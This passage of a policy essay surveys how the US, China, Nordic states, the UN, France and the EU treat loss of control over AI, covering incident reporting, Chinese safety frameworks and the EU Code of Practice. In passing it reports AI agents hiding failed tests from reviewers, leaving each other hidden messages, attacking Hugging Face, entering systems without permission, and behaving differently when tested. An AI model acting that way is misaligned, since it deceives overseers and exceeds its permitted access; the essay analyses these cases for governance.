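Michael's committee may have more practical effect. Its task is to work out how AI companies should give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count as a hack. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a model that hid failed tests from its reviewers, or a sudden rise in the share of the developer's research done by AI. If the danger was loss of control, a government would need these warnings most, because they could come before any damage.

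The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) says the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Prosecutors would face much the same problem as in Britain, because the main federal hacking law covers only intentional access.

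### Why the administration refuses to slow down

Clayton argues for pressing on because the United States has rivals. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and said in a television interview that no American should think a slowdown "a good strategy". The White House adds that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should be their partner. Both arguments are about what the country would lose by regulating, not what would happen if the winner could not control its own system, which is one of the five problems Mitre had presented to the Senate.

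In the two-state game, a government that puts the risk of racing alone below 10% makes the same choice however much it trusts its rival. A president who considers the danger a hoax presumably puts the risk far lower, so better inspections in China would do little to change his choice. Inspections could change the choice of an official who shares Clayton's fear of coming second but takes loss of control seriously, by making it safe for both countries to hold back.

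Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once officials treat American primacy in technology as essential to national security, they can oppose any slowing of American AI as dangerous in itself. This is a fair description of the officials' reasoning, but it doesn't refute it. If China would use a lead to dominate other countries, a pause by American companies alone could be a serious mistake. Their case is much weaker against a pause that China also observed and inspectors could verify. Trump made such a pause harder to arrange by rejecting international governance of AI at the United Nations in September 2026. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

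A domestic slowdown would need the government's help too. Each company has a reason to keep going if its competitors do, and an agreement among them to delay new models could break competition law, which Ferguson's FTC helps enforce. The companies' public support for slowing down therefore commits them to little until officials say they may coordinate.

Compulsory incident reports would raise far fewer objections. They wouldn't stop anyone from training a model, so they are compatible with Clayton's wish to be first, and they would cover developers that never signed the accord. The Force's report is supposed to recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Biden used a 1950 law to demand such information, and the Force could recommend using it again. Trump would then be restoring part of an order he revoked on his first day.

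## How China, other states and the United Nations have treated the threat

Xi Jinping, China's president, has taken a different public position from Trump. At the 2026 World AI Forum he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements, records that he also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi, who leads the country that American officials most fear losing a race to, has therefore accepted the second of the three claims, that people could lose control of AI. It is harder to establish whether Chinese companies are required to do anything about that risk.

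### Chinese texts on loss of control

The most detailed Chinese account of the danger comes from National Technical Committee 260, which writes cybersecurity standards. It released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. Most of the risks in it are ordinary, such as job losses and data centres' electricity use. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also highlights an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The committee imagined such a system gathering resources, copying itself and seeking power, which is close to what Bostrom expected of agents with almost any goal. Self-awareness is an odd inclusion, since a machine could resist being switched off without it.

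The second version of the framework followed on 15 September 2025 and gave the subject more prominence. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat it as a guide to what China's technical experts and policy advisers think, and find growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to China Daily, the committee added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity".

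Wang's phrase comes close to the third claim, that loss of control could end humanity. He was interpreting the framework rather than setting policy, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published his commentary on its website. Officials there were evidently willing to let readers connect the framework with human survival.

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, names AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. It is a general plan and does not work through a worst case as British planners do. The white paper *China's National Security in the New Era*, from May 2025, covers AI as part of a doctrine that spans about twenty fields, from food to outer space. That doctrine puts political security first, which means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. An official who follows it could reasonably treat a chatbot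 that criticises the Party as a more urgent problem than an agent that resists shutdown.

### The agreement on nuclear weapons

China's most specific promise about human control concerns nuclear weapons. When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use such weapons. Biden had given American agencies a similar rule the month before, so he conceded little by agreeing. China had not made such a promise in public before.

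The statement has no legal force, and neither side agreed to inspections. Inspections would be difficult anyway, because inspectors can count missiles, but the software that advises a commander can change overnight without altering anything they could see. The promise also covers only the final decision. If an AI system warned a president that missiles would land in ten minutes and recommended a launch for reasons nobody had time to check, the president would still make the decision, but with information and advice that came entirely from the machine.

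Even so, the two leaders showed that rivals can agree on a limit to AI when neither gains much from crossing it. Agreeing to limit the training of more capable models would be far harder, because each side expects large benefits from them.

### Policy or diplomacy

There are good reasons to read the Chinese texts as diplomacy. TC260 wrote the first version of its framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had presented to other countries in 2023, and supplied an official English translation. In that version, TC260 called for open platforms and a broad consensus on a global system of governance. Geopolitechs compares it to a "declaration" of goals and principles, and notes that the regulator has not rushed into binding law. China also has an interest in restraint if it is behind, because an agreement that slows every developer hurts the leader most. MIRI campaigns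 for an international agreement on superintelligence, so it has a reason to collect the encouraging statements.

In China, a technical document can have force without becoming law. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 published detailed requirements for such services, and regulators used them when deciding which chatbots could be released. The requirements mostly cover issues such as forbidden content and discrimination.

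The committee's more recent work could follow the same path. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the second framework makes technical recommendations for every stage of a system's life. In 2026 the committee made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese policy, describes a report that proposes eight new standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. The report mainly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

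The language about loss of control therefore seems to guide what Chinese experts work on, but it does not yet restrain companies much. It would fully become policy if, for example, regulators required companies to show, before selling an AI agent, that an operator could interrupt it. Foreign governments could observe such a rule more easily than they could judge Xi's sincerity.

### The call for control of frontier AI

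The broadest joint statement by national leaders came from neither superpower. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories were responding to the summer's incidents. They wrote that capable AI systems had got round the safeguards on tests, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made three demands:

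1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations (UN) should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

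The leaders described "serious risks to safety and security" but did not mention extinction or superintelligence, so a government could sign without accepting that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), went further. It cited the view of António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. Guterres seems to use "existential risk" more loosely than Bostrom or Ord. Inequality would meet Ord's definition only if it permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

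The first demand would have done little to prevent the incidents that prompted it. Those happened while developers and AISI were testing models, and the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that applies before release would not have covered that model, and more testing without better isolation could cause more accidents. The second demand fits the summer's events better, because OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for two months before the attack, and a shared report could have alerted other laboratories. The third depends on being able to tell when AI has crossed a threshold, and whether it had crossed even Anthropic's own threshold on AI research could not be determined from METR's figures.

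Accounts differ on how many supporters the call had. Stubb's office announced 22 leaders from 20 countries. The 22 names on the launch list include two Finnish leaders and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so the list represents 20 countries and the Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined the call, which remained open to other leaders, or the count included Finland twice.

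The signatories included countries outside the Nordic region, such as Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Burnham, who was already promoting his own agreement through the G20, was among the leaders who had not signed. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was on the launch list.

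### Why smaller states act

A state that cannot build frontier models could still be harmed if someone else lost control of one. Suppose the two-state game had a third state that could not race but would suffer the same loss in a catastrophe. It would expect to lose 1.5 points if one of the others raced and 2 if both did, with no chance of the winner's gains. Nothing it built at home would change those figures, so its best option would be to try to change the others' behaviour.

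Finland also relies on private and often foreign companies for many of its critical digital services, according to a report covered by Jarmala (2026) in *Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta*. If an AI agent disabled one of those companies' data centres, Finnish officials might have no authority over the agent, its developer or the data centre.

Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, appointed a group in September to study what AI means for foreign and security policy. She argued in the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group* that AI's effects on the balance of power and state sovereignty had received too little attention. Patrik Gayer, an executive at the Finnish company NestAI, chaired the group. Its seven other members included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, the economist Luis Garicano and Janka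 Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations.

The group delivered its report on 30 November. Most of the advice reported in Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026) is about winning investment. The group wanted Finland to prepare 50 sites where companies could build data centres without negotiating separately with each authority. It argued that demand for computing power exceeds supply, so companies will go wherever they can build soonest, but warned that this advantage is temporary. It also advised against offering companies cheap electricity. Nordic Defence Sector's *Expert group urges Finland to build hardened data centres* (2026) adds that the group wanted hardened data centres, possibly underground. None of the group's ten recommendations is binding, and the government has six months to decide which to adopt.

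A government can ask others to control AI and still want its own share of the industry, and developers may listen to Finland more if they need its electricity and land. But the two aims can conflict. Hardening a data centre protects its computers from an enemy but doesn't make the AI running on them easier to control. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a site where a foreign company trained its most advanced AI would also be a target for sabotage. Valtonen responded to the report by saying that AI should strengthen Finns' security and wellbeing and remain under human control. The government could pursue both aims by reserving the right to inspect and disconnect any site it leases.

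Norway will chair digital cooperation between the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). At a meeting of the region's ministers, Norway's Torgeir Micaelsen promised to make frontier AI safety the main priority. The ministers also adopted a statement about relying too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. Together, these countries could share testers and incident reports that none of them could easily provide alone.

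### The United Nations in September 2026

The call was timed for the week when world leaders gather in New York. On the day it was launched, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The General Assembly had created the panel of 40 experts in 2025 to assess evidence about AI for all member states, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. The panel advises governments but cannot tell them what to do. Its warning was about safeguards that had already failed in public, so it did not depend on any forecast of superintelligence.

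In his farewell address the next day, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" rather than a halt. The phrase suggests that developers should go no faster than people can keep AI safe, a point Støre had made when he launched the call. Someone would still have to decide how fast that is. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A secretary-general cannot impose such a framework, and Trump rejected international control of AI in his own speech.

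Other leaders had different worries. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, criticised a handful of technology companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI could deepen inequality. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. He acknowledged that a race to build frontier models was under way and said France meant to take part. To many governments, then, the immediate problem is that a few foreign companies own the technology and decide how it is used, whether or not the models stay under human control. The September call addressed this concern by asking countries not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, which may have helped it win support outside Europe.

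On 23 September the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Agents belonging to one of these companies had carried out the summer's largest attack, and another of the companies was the target. All three men asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Their agreement is useful because developers hold most of the information that any such system would need, but it does not amount to support for a regulator with the power to stop them.

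The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but any permanent member can veto them. The Council could therefore impose binding limits on AI only if neither the United States nor China vetoed them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted countries to act without waiting for such limits. He called on each country to license AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

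The last of these is most clearly within a small state's power, but it would mostly hurt the state itself. A developer could lose Finland's market of 5.6 million people without much harm, whereas Finnish companies and hospitals would lose tools that their foreign competitors kept. The threat is stronger when a large group of countries makes it together.

### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks after the September call, Macron persuaded some of the companies to sign a declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It also stresses incident reporting and verification, and lists the September call among the efforts it builds on.

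Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Only six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had backed the September call, so 15 of the countries that launched it did not sign this one. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign either, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

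CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so each company can still decide how much danger is acceptable. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 had the same weakness. Suppose one company releases a model only if it estimates the chance of a catastrophe at below one in a million, while another accepts one in a thousand. Both could truthfully report that their models had passed an assessment, although the second company had accepted a thousand times the risk.

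OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed in September, so a promise to build a shutdown mechanism should come with a test that the mechanism works. The declaration would be more useful if outside evaluators tried to shut systems down under realistic conditions and published the results.

### What European law requires

The European Union has gone beyond declarations and passed a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has placed special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not mention extinction. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's cancelled order. GPT-4's training is thought to have used enough computing to exceed the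 European threshold but not the American one.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include much of what the theorists warned about, such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in goals and power-seeking.

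Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has about 450 million people, so a developer would find it far harder to leave that market than Finland's.

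The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities.

| What the model was involved in | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The five-day reporting period starts when a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and the period would have started only then. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time before it has to report, unless regulators also punish poor monitoring.

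The Code has the same weakness as the Paris declaration because it lets companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge a definition that looks too lax, but it would need evidence about a danger that nobody knows how to measure well. A developer that set a limit on "loss of control" could meet the Code's documentation requirements with tests that might not show how its model behaves in ordinary use, because the model can behave differently when it detects a test.

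A larger gap may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can point out that, under the Code, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during training. But a company that keeps a model for its own research could argue that it never put the model on the market, and companies often keep their most capable models. If courts accepted that argument, Europe's rules on loss of control would apply to a chatbot on sale in Helsinki but not to a more powerful agent doing AI research in San Francisco.
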